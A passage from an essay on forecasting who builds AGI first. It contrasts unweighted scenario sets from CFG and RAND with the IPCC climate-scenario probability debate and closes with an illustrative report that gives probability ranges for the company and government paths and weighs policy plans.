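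CFG considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. Yet it still judged likelihood when it discarded implausible combinations and when it concluded that scenarios without disruption are "unlikely". For example, it excluded as unrealistic an arms race between the US and China that starts before AI can automate AI research. That removes one version of the government path, in which states begin large projects early. CFG also excluded a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which it said was not unlikely but mattered less for policy. A reader who sees only the finished scenarios can't tell which futures are missing because CFG thought them improbable.

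RAND's scenarios depend less on likelihood. CFG names RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* as one of its models because it connects groups of technological breakthroughs to specific military and political crises. Participants in RAND's exercise about an AGI crisis could test their plans without agreeing on how likely the crisis was. The exercise would be less useful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for that crisis rather than another.

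### How readers weighted the climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about unweighted scenarios for over twenty years. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, gave them no probabilities and described them all as equally valid. The following year, it used them to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge how serious the threat of warming was without knowing how likely the high and low projections were. He added that if experts did not estimate the probabilities, users would guess them, probably with less knowledge. He showed that people could get quite different odds of dangerous warming from the same scenarios, depending on how they combined the scenarios with climate models.

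Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped lead the scenario work, replied that emissions, unlike physical quantities, depend on what people decide. Nobody can repeat the century to find out how often each scenario occurs, and a probability might give policymakers false confidence about something they could still change.

Their argument applies particularly well to the government path. If an adviser tells a president that there is a 10% chance of a government building AGI first, that figure is partly a prediction of what the president will do. The adviser can avoid this problem by giving conditional probabilities, such as 30% if the president starts a project and 5% if not (both figures are illustrative). The president can use these to decide whether to start one, whereas two unweighted scenarios would show only that both outcomes were possible.

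Later events mostly supported Schneider's prediction about readers. Around 2011, climate researchers introduced four new pathways, again without probabilities. Only the highest, RCP8.5, assumed no policy to limit emissions, and many studies called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. RCP8.5 involved about 5°C of warming by 2100 and a large expansion of coal, while policies at the time pointed to about 3°C. They thought it was still useful for studying extreme risks but should not be presented as the most likely outcome.

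Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had closely followed it. This was a reasonable argument for using the pathway for the near term, but much weaker evidence that coal use would keep growing until 2100. They were also arguing about how likely the pathway was, which its designers had left open.

Readers could easily do the same with AGI scenarios. Someone who gave CFG's five scenarios equal weight would put the chance of a plateau, in which AI does not reach general intelligence, at 20%. If CFG had split that scenario in two, the same reader would have put it at 33%. Authors who think equal weights are wrong should therefore say so, even if they can offer only rough alternatives. They can still write detailed scenarios to help people plan.

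### A model report on the AGI paths

A forecaster can combine the three approaches by giving probability ranges, listing the comparisons that hold throughout those ranges, and using scenarios to test plans, as in the following report. Its numbers are illustrative and use the arrival rates from the sensitivity test, with a catch-all entry given the same rates as emergence.

The report uses the Manifold market's threshold for AGI, 95% of remote jobs. It credits whoever had the final say over the research on the day a system first met that threshold, even if nobody outside knew. Open releases by companies count as company successes, so "open source" means independent projects. "Accident" covers only builders who were not trying to create AGI. All the figures assume that someone eventually builds AGI.

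| Path | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 43–91% | 72% |
| Government | 5–43% | 17% |
| Independent open projects | 1–17% | 5% |
| Emergence | 0.4–6% | 6% for the last three together |
| Accident | 0.4–6% | |
| Anything else | 0.4–6% | |

The low end of each range combines the lowest rate for that path with the highest rates for all the others, and the high end does the reverse. The best guesses add up to 100% so others can score them later. The last three paths share one figure because giving each 2% would suggest the forecaster considered them equally likely. No single word describes the likelihood of the company path well, since its range runs from "about as likely as not" to "very likely" on the IPCC's scale.

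Throughout the report's ranges, the company path is ahead of every other path, and the government path is ahead of emergence, accident and anything else. The ranges don't settle any other comparison, including whether the first AGI is more likely to come from a company than from all the other paths combined.

These conclusions rest on several assumptions:

- Every path is already under way and has a constant arrival rate. If companies' progress speeds up as they approach AGI, the company path deserves more than 72%.
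- No government takes over a leading company's laboratory well before AGI, which could put governments first.
- Regulation does not hold back the leading companies much more than their rivals.
- AGI needs a great deal of computing power, which keeps independent projects and accidents unlikely.

For each assumption that might fail, the forecaster names a warning sign, such as a state moving hundreds of AI researchers to a secure site. The forecaster also sets a date for reviewing the report.

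The uncertainty affects which of the three plans looks best. At the best guess, auditing companies saves about 38 on average and the emergency team about 34. At the top of the company path's range, the audits save 46 and the team 35, but at the bottom the audits save only 25 and the team 34. A government that trusts the best guess would choose the audits by a small margin, while one that worries more about being wrong would train the team. A government could also start with the team and add inspections if a state began to gather researchers at a secure site.
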